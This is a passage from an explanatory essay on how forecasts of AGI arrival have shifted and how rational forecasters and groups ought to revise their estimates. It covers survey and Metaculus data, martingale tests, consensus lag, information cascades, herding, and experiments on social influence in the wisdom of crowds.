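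It is harder to tell how much of this came from people changing their minds. Many people who have forecast on the question since 2023 had probably not done so in 2020. Because the site gives recent forecasts so much weight, the forecast could rise or fall by two years because a few dozen visitors happened to differ from the previous few dozen. The fall from 50 years to six is much harder to explain this way. The users' apparent enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the fall either, since they were presumably just as enthusiastic in 2020, which would have made the forecast early from the start.

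Metaculus could measure the four parts more easily than AI Impacts can, because its users have accounts and revise their own forecasts. It would only need to compare the forecasts that the same people made on two dates, giving each person equal weight.

Turnover is also a less convincing explanation when several groups move together. 80,000 Hours found that estimates had shortened in recent years among company leaders, AI researchers and all three groups of forecasters it looked at. For turnover to explain this, each group would have had to replace its sceptics at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods, have all moved to earlier dates. This agreement is good evidence that opinion really has changed, but weaker evidence that the new dates are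 right, since the people behind all three methods have watched the same AI systems and can read one another's forecasts.

### Is AGI always 15 to 25 years away?

The researchers' median forecast was 45 years away in 2016 but only 18 years away in 2024, when the median date was 2042. If it had stayed 45 years away, the date would have moved about a year later every year, reaching 2069 in 2024. The forecast therefore doesn't fit the familiar complaint, often traced to Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's work on past AI predictions, that AGI always stays 15 to 25 years away.

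The surveys' distances were 45, 38, 24 and 18 years. The first two are well outside the supposed range. The last two, from the 2023 and 2024 surveys, are inside it and could make the claim seem right on their own, but the distance was still shrinking by more than a year per year. Metaculus's distance fell from 50 years to 16 and then to six, so it started above the range and ended below it. The claim is wrong about both of these consensus forecasts.

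Some individual researchers might say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 20 years away in whatever decade they are asked. When the 2023 survey asked researchers how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer, as Adamczewski tabulated it, was exactly 20. That is a round number, far enough away to allow for unsolved problems and near enough to be interesting. But the middle 70% of answers ran from seven years to 50, so many respondents said something else. A habit of answering 20 also can't explain why answers to the same question had shortened by about 12 years since 2022.

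Another round of ESPAI in December 2026 would be a fairer test, because the researchers' median forecast is now inside the range and could stay there. If the median were again 18 years away, the date would be 2044, two years later than last time. If it stayed at 2042, it would be 16 years away. Any date before 2041 would fall outside the range.

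## How does a forecast move when it follows the evidence?

Most of the fall in the researchers' median after 2022 probably came from people changing their minds, though perhaps by too much or too little. Nobody can inspect the reasoning of a thousand survey respondents, but their forecasts contain some clues, because a probability that follows the evidence has to move in certain ways whatever the evidence is.

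### Why a rational forecaster can't predict her own revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and fully expects to say 30% next year. She is making a mistake, because if she already knows that she will be persuaded, she should be persuaded now. She may think that her forecast will change, but the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average out at the probability she holds today:

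expected future probability = present probability.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The earlier example of Bayes' rule shows why it holds. The forecaster began at 20% and thought there was a 28% chance that an AI system would have finished a difficult project by now. She would move to 43% if it had and to 11% if it hadn't. The weighted average is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is the 20% she started with. So if a finished project would raise her forecast, an unfinished one has to lower it. People violate this requirement when they raise their forecasts after every impressive result but never lower them when an expected result fails to appear.

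A forecaster who follows the evidence should expect her revisions to average zero, though she may be able to predict their likely direction. This forecaster is much more likely to move down than up, but the rise would be 23 percentage points and the fall only 9, so the two balance when weighted by their probabilities. The common statement of the rule, "the direction of revisions should be unpredictable", is therefore slightly wrong.

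This matters for any question that asks whether something will happen by a given date. Suppose there is a constant 5% chance of AGI each year. With 14 years to go before the deadline, the chance of meeting it is 51%. After a year without AGI it is 49%, and after another it is 46%. Each year also carried a 5% chance that the forecast would jump to 100%, which balances these small falls on average. A reader who sees only the steady decline might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was gradually correcting a mistake.

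The rule also applies only to probabilities. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about the forecasting site, shows that log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) generally don't obey it. In the project example, the forecaster's current log-odds are −1.39, but the weighted average of her possible future log-odds is −1.58. Running the test on log-odds would therefore show a downward drift even though her forecast is perfectly rational.

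A forecaster's revisions need only be unpredictable from what she knows. An engineer who has used an unreleased model may be able to predict that outsiders will move their dates earlier when the company releases it. The outsiders aren't irrational, because they haven't seen the model.

### Do revisions follow one another?

A forecaster's own past revisions are certainly among the things she knows, so they shouldn't help anyone predict her next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test. It takes a series of forecasts of the same event and looks at whether each revision is correlated with the one before:

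this revision = a + b × previous revision + error.

If the forecaster uses all her information each time, b should be zero. Suppose instead that some news justifies moving from 20% to 40%, but she moves gradually, to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. Each revision is half the previous one, so b is positive, and an observer who saw the first move could have predicted the rest. If she had jumped to 50% and then come back to 40%, the fall after the rise would have made b negative.

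Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, whereas efficient forecasters should have produced about as many negative correlations as positive ones. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments between 1978 and 1982 and also found that four major forecasters took in news slowly. The pattern looked as if forecasters disliked making large, sudden changes. That reluctance is understandable when clients remember last quarter's forecast, but it leaves the published forecast out of date.

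### How much movement is too much?

A forecaster can also be too restless. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how far a probability travels with how much the forecaster learns. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

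expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability moves from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. Under the martingale rule, q equals p on average, so the right side is zero on average and the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, her uncertainty ends at zero, so her expected total movement equals her initial uncertainty. For a forecast that starts at 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

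Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 60% in four equal steps. Each step contributes 0.1², or 0.01, so the movement is 0.04. Her uncertainty rises by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This doesn't violate the rule, because the rule is about the average over all the paths her forecast might have taken, and this is only one of them.

Suppose that AI has to pass a different milestone each year for AGI by 2035 to remain possible. Each success raises a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 by ten percentage points, and a failure sends it to zero. Under the martingale rule, her current forecast must equal the forecast she expects, on average, to hold next year. If her forecast is now 20%, the chance of success this year must be two in three, because two-thirds of 30% is 20%.

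| What happens | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in year 1 | 33.3% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Fails in year 2 | 16.7% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Fails in year 3 | 10.0% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Fails in year 4 | 6.7% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Passes every year and reaches 60% | 33.3% | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.08** | **0.08** |

The averages agree, as they must. A rational forecaster in this situation would follow the suspicious-looking path one time in three. Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that nobody can reject a single path as irrational for moving too little, because some stream of evidence makes a series of tiny steps quite likely.

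A single forecaster's path can be evidence of too much movement, but only if the movement is extremely large. By their formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2. A forecaster who jumped directly between 20% and 60% would need 14 jumps to exceed that.

The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a fairly stable trait. Careless reporting also adds movement, but it could explain the whole excess only if someone who believed 50% might easily report 30% or 70%. For prices on a large sports betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction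 were close to equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very brief fluctuations.

### Median dates drift

People usually publish AI timelines as median years, and median years don't obey the martingale rule.

With the earlier constant 5% yearly chance, the chance that AGI has *not* arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 13 years and 49% after 14, so the median is about 14 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the same calculation still puts the median about 14 years away, so the median date moves one year later for each year without arrival.

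| Year, if AGI has not arrived | Median year | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2040 | 51% |
| 2031 | 2045 | 37% |
| 2036 | 2050 | 19% |

By 2036 this forecaster has moved her date ten years later, though she has never changed her opinion about how fast AI is progressing and none of her forecasts was mistaken. A critic could still mock her for always saying that AGI is 14 years off. The chance of early arrival doesn't fully offset the drift in her median. There is a 5% chance that AGI arrives within a year and a 95% chance that her median will be 15 years from now, which averages 14.3 years rather than 14. Her *mean* year does follow the rule. It is 20 years away, and a 95% chance of its moving one year later exactly balances a 5% chance of its moving 19 years earlier.

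The drift can be faster than a year per year. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Her median is again about 14 years away. After five years without AGI, she thinks the 2% figure is about 60% likely, and her median is nearly 17 years away, so the median date has moved eight years later. But someone who is almost sure that AGI will arrive within a year or two of 2040 learns nothing from its absence in 2031 and has no reason to change their forecast.

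A forecaster's date can stay the same even though her opinion has changed. If a constant-rate forecaster says 2040 in 2026 and still says 2040 in 2031, she must have become more optimistic, because without new evidence she would have moved to 2045. On this view, the researchers' median for HLMI, which moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, would reflect a change of opinion larger than 19 years.

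Medians also exaggerate some changes. A forecaster might give AGI a 48% chance of arriving by 2032, in case present methods are enough, and a 52% chance of arriving after 2060, in case they aren't. Her median year is somewhere in the 2060s. If encouraging news raises the 48% by three points to 51%, her median moves about thirty years earlier, to 2032 or slightly before, and a newspaper would report a dramatic change of mind.

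Group forecasts add a complication, because a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that the median change in members' forecasts need not equal the change in the group's median. If three people's forecasts move from 2030, 2040 and 2060 to 2036, 2041 and 2038 respectively, two have moved later, but the group's median has moved two years earlier, from 2040 to 2038.

For all these reasons, a list of someone's past dates is a poor test of her rationality. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person if we don't know how uncertain she was. A forecaster whose mean year swung from 2060 to 2035 and back might be foolish, or she might have thought an extremely wide range of dates possible and learned something important each time. If she also reports the variance of each forecast, we can test her rationality,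 because the expected squared movement of a rational forecaster's mean year equals the expected fall in that variance. (In the 5% example, both are 19 squared years.) A forecaster who wants others to be able to check her revisions should therefore publish a whole curve each time, or at least the probability for one fixed year.

### Why an average can lag behind its members

The martingale rule applies to a person. It doesn't have to apply to a consensus, even if every member follows it.

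Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and everyone in a group starts with a forecast of 2060. Each member then does private research that produces an estimate of the date. The estimates are centred on 2040, but any one could be decades out. If the research is about as reliable as the starting forecast, each member should give the two equal weight. A member whose estimate is 2020 moves to 2040, one whose estimate is 2050 moves to 2055, and one whose estimate is 2060 stays at 2060.

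The errors in the private estimates cancel out, so the average estimate is 2040. But every member still gives half the weight to 2060, which doesn't cancel, so the average forecast is 2050. If everyone does another round of research and again gives it half the weight, the average moves to 2045, and after one more round to 2042 or 2043. Each member makes the best use of the information they have, but an observer who can see only the average would notice that each move was followed by another in the same direction and conclude from Nordhaus's test that the members were too slow. The average lags for the same reason that the mean of several probabilities was too cautious in the coin example.

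(Half is the right weight in later rounds only if something keeps adding uncertainty, such as rapid change in the field. If nothing does, the second round of research deserves a weight of one-third, and the average goes from 2050 to about 2047. It lags even more.)

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found a way to measure this lag. They compare the error in the average forecast with its latest revision:

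outcome − average forecast = c + b × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + error.

In the example, the average moves by −10 years, from 2060 to 2050, and its remaining error is −10 years. In the next round, it moves by −5 years and its remaining error is −5 years. The slope, b, is 1 both times. In general, if members give new information a weight of G, then b = (1 − G)/G. The average reacts fully to new information when b is zero and underreacts when b is positive.

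For forecasts of American inflation from 1969 to 2010, the estimated slope was 1.23, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.45 on new information. So professional economists, as a group, revised their forecasts by less than half as much as their combined information warranted.

The same slope could have other causes. Perhaps forecasters use new information fully when they look at it but don't look every quarter. If half the group sees the new evidence and moves from 2060 to 2040 while the other half stays at 2060, the average is 2050, just as before. On this explanation, the inflation result means that forecasters updated every six to seven months on average. Or perhaps they know the right answer and approach it gradually to avoid seeming inconsistent, as Nordhaus and Durlauf suspected. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this also produces a positive slope, so the slope alone can't identify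 the cause. But they found similar results among consumers and in expectations inferred from financial markets, where a forecaster's reputation can't be the reason.

They also found that the lag shrank during recessions and largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when everyone saw the same event and knew it mattered. If AI researchers are similar, their consensus should lag least after a conspicuous event like the release of ChatGPT, and most when progress comes through many results that only specialists notice.

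### When individuals overreact and the consensus doesn't

If consensus forecasts moved slowly only because information is scattered among forecasters, an individual forecaster's revisions would not predict their errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested this on two long-running American surveys that record each forecaster's answers on growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other economic quantities.

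The slope for the consensus was positive in 17 of 22 series, which confirmed that averages tend to underreact. When Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individuals, the slope was negative in 14 series, which meant that individuals typically overreacted, raising or lowering their forecasts too far.

The 2060 example shows how both can be true. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters typically react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. At that rate, a member who should give her own research half the weight would give it three-quarters.

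| Weight on own research | Average forecast | Slope for the consensus | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half (correct) | 2050 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 2045 | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| All of it | 2040 | 0 | −½ |

At three-quarters, the member whose research suggested 2020 moves to 2030 when she should have stopped at 2040. She gives her own findings too much weight and still doesn't know what the others found, so the group's average doesn't reach 2040. The average nevertheless improves as members overreact to their own findings. An organiser who wanted an accurate consensus might therefore prefer forecasters who overreact slightly, although anyone who relied on just one of them would be worse off.

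Some series don't fit this pattern. Individuals underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates, and the consensus overreacted on federal government spending. A negative slope can also be an artefact. If a forecaster accidentally types a number that is too high, the mistake makes her upward revision larger and her forecast too high, which looks like overreaction. To check for this, Bordalo and colleagues compared the error at one forecast horizon with the revision at another, and individuals still seemed to overreact.

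Whether people react too much or too little may depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. One product launch is usually weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, while several years of faster-than-expected progress are strong evidence. A forecaster with this bias could revise their forecast too much after each new model and still revise it too little over the decade.

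### Can these tests judge AI timelines?

These tests can't do much yet, mainly because AGI has not arrived and Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression needs to know how wrong each forecast was. Even the arrival of AGI would supply only one outcome, which is useless for testing individuals. If everyone starts at 2060, each person's error is the true year minus 2060, minus her own revision. Each extra year of revision changes the error by one year in the opposite direction, so the slope across individuals is always −1. A careless analyst would conclude from this slope that everyone had overreacted, whatever they had done.

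The slope from inflation forecasts is a weak basis for predicting how much further the AI consensus will move. The researchers' date for HLMI moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and a slope of 1.23 would imply another shift of about six years, to 2036. But economists forecast inflation every quarter and soon see the result, whereas different researchers answered each AI survey. The lag also depends on forecasters having different information, and most evidence about AI is public. If a widely read benchmark result is misleading, the consensus may already have moved too far.

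AI forecasters can also see one another's dates. If a member of the invented group saw the average move from 2060 to 2050, and knew that everyone had given their research half the weight, they could work out that the average estimate from that research was 2040 and move their own forecast straight to that date. Economists in the American survey of inflation forecasts couldn't do this, because they didn't see the average before answering. A visible consensus might therefore lag less behind the evidence, if people use it to work out what others know rather than copy it.

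Nordhaus's test and Augenblick and Rabin's are easier to apply because they don't require knowing the outcome, but they do require long series of forecasts. Four rounds of ESPAI provide three revisions and only two pairs of successive revisions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) addresses a similar shortage in economics by pooling forecasts of different events. An analyst could likewise pool ESPAI's forecasts for dozens of milestones, but one impressive language model can shift half of those forecasts together, so they provide far fewer independent tests than the number of milestones suggests.

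Augenblick and Rabin recommend that their test use enough data for total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 20% has an expected total movement of 0.16, so the test would need about 19 such questions, each followed until its answer is known. Thousands of people asked about AGI would all be reacting to the same news, so their forecasts could not replace these questions.

Following named individuals avoids the problem of changing samples. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows people who have given specific dates at least twice. Two of them moved their dates later and then, in 2026, moved them earlier. That doesn't look like the slow, one-way adjustment that Nordhaus found, but two or three dates per person are too few to conclude more.

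Forecasters also change their methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes changes to a model that had relied on measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The forecasters had come to think that this approach had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an AI that can replace programmers. A forecast revised for that reason can move without any new events, because the forecasters have reconsidered how to interpret the evidence. The economist Roman Frydman and his co-authors raise the same problem for economics in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, which criticises Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression for assuming that forecasters keep the same strategy.

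These tests also can't identify a forecaster who missed news, only one who handled it badly. A person who ignores most of the evidence but updates correctly on the rest will satisfy the martingale rule. So will someone who never changes her probability, since her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both zero.

Questions that will soon have answers offer a better test. LEAP's panelists have already forecast how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026. If the institute asked the same people for probabilities on a few dozen such questions every month until the answers were known, it could measure whether their forecasts tend to move too slowly or too far. They might treat AGI differently, but an expert who consistently moved her forecasts for next year's benchmarks only half as far as the evidence warranted would have good reason to reconsider her date for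 AGI.

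## Can forecasters converge without new evidence?

Forecasters react to one another as well as to news about AI. If they all move their dates closer together, they can reach complete agreement without anyone having learned anything about AI. But a forecast can also reveal something the forecaster knows, so people who agree after comparing dates may have good reason to.

### Agreement by averaging

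In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how a group reaches a consensus. Everyone starts with an estimate. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the group's latest estimates, including their own, and the weights never change.

Suppose Ann expects AGI in 2030, Ben in 2045 and Cara in 2090. In one version, each gives half the weight to their own date and a quarter to each of the other two. In another, Ann is famous. Ben and Cara each split the weight equally between their own date and Ann's, while Ann gives 80% to her own date and 10% to each of theirs. The table lists their dates in the order Ann, Ben, Cara.

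| Round | Equal influence | Ann is famous |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030, 2045, 2090 | 2030, 2045, 2090 |
| 1 | 2049, 2053, 2064 | 2038, 2038, 2060 |
| 2 | 2053, 2054, 2057 | 2040, 2038, 2049 |
| 3 | 2055, 2055, 2056 | 2040, 2039, 2044 |
| Eventually | 2055 | 2041 |

In both versions, people whose starting dates were up to 60 years apart come to agree without learning anything new about AI. With equal influence, they settle on the plain average of their starting dates, 2055. When Ann is famous, her starting date gets five-sevenths of the weight and the others get one-seventh each, so they settle on (5 × 2030 + 2045 + 2090)/7, or about 2041. The two results differ by 14 years only because the three people give one another's opinions different weights.

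Now suppose Ann ignores the others, but they still give her forecast half the weight. Ben and Cara will both end up at 2030, her date. If one forecaster never changes her date, a whole field can converge on it, whether or not it is right.

Averaging once may be sensible, because Ann's date is evidence of things she knows and Ben doesn't. Repeating the process is harder to defend, because by the second round Ann's date includes some of Ben's opinion, which he is treating as new evidence.

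### Agreement that carries information

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event if they start with the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for it. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

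Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how two people with the same prior would reach agreement. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the two take turns announcing their probabilities, and update each time, they will agree after a finite number of turns, provided that there are only finitely many things either could have learned.

Forecasters can often converge after exchanging forecasts once. Suppose Ann and Ben both begin with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4. Ann privately sees evidence that triples her odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Ben sees separate evidence that doubles his to 2 to 4, or 33%. When Ben announces 33%, Ann can work out that his evidence doubled his odds, so she doubles hers to 6 to 4, or 60%. Ben likewise triples his odds after hearing Ann's 43%, and also gets 60%. This is higher than either original forecast because each reflected only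 one of the two pieces of evidence. Averaging the forecasts would have given a probability between 33% and 43%.

Forecasters who only average their forecasts always stay within the range they started with, so a group that moves outside that range must have pooled some information or received some news.

Convergence sometimes takes longer. Suppose there are nine equally likely scenarios, and AGI arrives by 2040 only in scenarios 3 and 4. Ann can tell whether the true scenario is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben can tell whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups the other can tell apart. The true scenario is 1.

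1. Ann knows it is one of 1–3, so she says one-third. She would have said the same for 4–6, so Ben still can't rule out scenario 4.
2. Ben knows it is one of 1–4, so he says one-half.
3. Ann says one-third again.
4. Ben now realises that Ann isn't looking at 4–6. If she were, his one-half would have told her that the truth was scenario 4, and she would have said 100%. He moves to one-third, and they agree.

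Ann's refusal to change her forecast persuaded Ben. In DeGroot's model, a forecaster who refuses to change also pulls the others toward her forecast, but her refusal gives them no information.

Even ideal forecasters can agree before they have pooled what they know. If Ann and Ben each privately toss a coin and forecast whether the coins match, both will say 50% and neither will have reason to revise. They would know the answer if they shared their results instead of their probabilities.

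People who forecast AI don't meet Aumann's conditions, mainly because they don't share a prior. As the earlier example of Bayes' rule showed, two forecasters who began at 20% and 60% would stay far apart for a long time even if they agreed about every piece of evidence, and both could be rational. The theorem also assumes that everyone is honest and knows how the others reason. A listener who suspects that a company founder's early date is partly a sales pitch can't infer the founder's evidence from it.

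### Information cascades

People can also go wrong even when they interpret one another's opinions rationally. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a long line of sensible people can all follow the first few into a mistake, a pattern called an information cascade.

Suppose researchers declare in turn whether AGI will come before 2040 ("early") or after ("late"), and both are equally likely at first. Each researcher has done private research that has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer, which in this case is "late". Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own research.

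1. Ann's research happens to be wrong, and she says "early".
2. Ben's is wrong too, and he says "early".
3. Cara's research correctly points to "late". But she can infer that Ann's and Ben's both pointed to "early", which makes it two against one, so she says "early".
4. Dan knows that Cara would have said "early" whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her answer. If his research points to "late", he also faces two against one, and he says "early".

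Everyone after Dan is in the same position. A hundred researchers can all agree based on two people's research, and what the other 98 found never becomes public.

Ann and Ben are each wrong one time in three, so the chance that both are wrong is one in nine and the chance that both are right is four in nine. If they disagree, their findings cancel out and the next two researchers start afresh. A cascade, in which everyone follows the first pair to agree, is therefore wrong one time in five. Following is reasonable for each researcher, since a single finding is wrong more often than that. But if a hundred researchers had voted without hearing one another, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

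Cascades break easily, because anyone who understands how one started knows how little evidence it rests on. A single contrary public finding, no more reliable than anyone's private research, would be enough for the next researcher to give weight to their own findings again. Opinion could then change much more sharply than the new finding alone would justify. This could explain part of the sudden shift to earlier forecasts after ChatGPT, if many researchers had privately expected AI sooner than their colleagues seemed to, but nobody has tested this.

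A cascade also depends on people giving crude answers. If Cara had published her probability of "early" instead of a verdict, Dan could have worked out what her research had found, because the probability would have been 67% given her actual findings and 89% if they had agreed with Ann's and Ben's. Cascades are therefore more likely in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat AGI by 2040 as a serious possibility, than among people who publish detailed forecasts.

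The research group Convergence Analysis reviewed recent forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It found that most of the median dates were 10 to 40 years away, but warned against reading too much into the similarity, partly because of information cascades, in which forecasters follow one another's estimates. Forecasters who had independently studied the same evidence might also give similar dates, so we can't tell from the similarity alone which happened.

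### Forecasting for an audience

Cara followed the others because she thought they knew something. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes this reason from the discomfort of going against a crowd. For a professional forecaster, going against the crowd can also damage her career. If she gives the same date as everyone else and is wrong, few people will blame her in particular.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled forecasters' concern for their reputations in a 2006 paper on professional forecasting. Suppose clients judge how well informed a forecaster is by comparing her forecast with the outcome, and assume she is reporting her honest best estimate. She can then look better informed by moving her forecast towards what everyone already expected, because outcomes tend to fall near the expected value. If clients realise she has this motive, they will allow for it. The model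 then predicts vaguer forecasts, with no consistent bias towards the expected value.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also modelled a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins, which reverses the incentive. Suppose nine forecasters say 2040, and a tenth also thinks 2040 is the best single guess. If she says 2040, she has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If she says 2036 instead, she wins whenever AGI arrives before 2038. If she thinks that is 35% likely, the insincere forecast more than triples her chance of winning.

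Herding and the wish to stand out probably both affect public AI timelines. A junior researcher may not want to be the only person in the department who says 2029, while someone promoting a book on the future gets little attention for repeating the survey median. Herding makes forecasters seem to agree more than they do, and the wish to stand out has the opposite effect. Surveys that publish only group results mostly avoid both problems, since respondents gain nothing by conforming or standing out.

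### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested social influence on questions with known answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for two others, and no information about others' answers for the remaining two.

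When students could see other people's answers, the spread of the group's answers fell sharply and the students became more confident, but the group's combined answer didn't become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the 12 answers lay on the less crowded side of the correct one (six at best), and social influence reduced this number by about one. An outsider consulting such a group could easily get a narrow range of answers that didn't include the correct one.

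The students' confidence was partly justified. By the formula for a crowd's error, if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. A typical student was therefore right to trust her final answer more than her first, but the students' agreement gave an outsider no reason to trust the group more.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result. They asked online groups of 40 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone was equally connected. In another 13, one central person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer.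 In eight control groups, people saw no one else's answers.

The table gives the error of each kind of group's average, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Group | Before influence | After influence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose answer pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose answer pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
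| No influence | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the equally connected groups, the spread of answers fell by over 40%, much as it did among the Zurich students, but the average answer became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. The averages improved because people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise more, even when Becker and colleagues compared people who were equally far from their neighbours' average.

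In an invented example, the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 100 and 170, so the average is 120. If all three move halfway to the average, it stays at 120. If the person who said 100 refuses to move and the others go halfway, the answers become 105, 100 and 145. The average falls to about 117, closer to the truth, because the person with the right answer gained influence by not moving.

This mechanism may not work for AGI forecasts. Someone who has carefully counted one layer of sweets has good reason to stick to their estimate, because the count makes it more likely to be right. Nobody can check a date for AGI that way, so the most stubborn forecasters could as easily be the most opinionated as the best informed. A field in which many people follow a few famous names also looks more like the groups with a central person, where the group's accuracy depended on that person's answer.

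Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied forecasters in a more realistic setting, on Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. They tracked what each user viewed before forecasting. The more public information users had viewed, including other people's forecasts, the less weight they gave to their private knowledge. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it reflected less of that private knowledge.

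People who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from those who don't. Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize on an experiment that restricted what users could see for randomly selected stocks. Forecasts made without seeing others' produced a more accurate consensus, and in November 2015 Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, herding did the most harm when influential users forecast early. If everyone copies one such user, the consensus is just that user's forecast.

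### Why the experiments disagree

The Zurich and online experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, people's answers moved closer together and individuals became more accurate. The experiments differ on whether the group's average moved towards the truth. Even in Zurich the group's error fell slightly, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to an accident of their design. They showed students the ordinary average, which a few huge guesses had made far too high, but judged the group by its geometric mean, which was a little too low. Seeing the high average led students to raise their guesses, which brought the group closer to the truth.

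Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, argues that the network property that matters most for a crowd's accuracy is how concentrated influence is in a few people. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 2,885 people. They found that the effect of this concentration depends on how people's first answers are distributed, so they argue that it can't be judged in isolation.

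The Zurich students' guesses about Switzerland's population density show how copying can improve a group's average. The true figure was 184 people per square kilometre. The median first guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the average to 2,644. If everyone had copied one student chosen at random, the average would usually have been closer to the truth, although complete dependence on one person is normally the worst arrangement. The same copying would almost certainly have made the average worse if the guesses had clustered evenly around the truth.

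In the Zurich and online experiments, everyone had to answer alone before seeing other people's answers, so the organisers had a full set of independent answers. Estimize users could look at other estimates first, and if they did, there was no record of what they would have said on their own. Forecasting AI timelines is usually more like Estimize, because most people hear several famous forecasts before they have thought seriously about the question.

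### Whose dates do people borrow?

In 2022, Sam Clarke suspected that people in the online communities that discuss AI risk were converging without new evidence. He argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that few people had formed independent impressions, and that everyone might be treating everyone else's date as separate evidence when all the dates came from about ten people. This would make them overconfident and lead groups of friends to converge on similar dates for no good reason.

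Clarke then ran a survey in October 2022, in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong (two discussion sites where AI risk is a major topic) ranked the three people they deferred to most. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who all write about AI risk.

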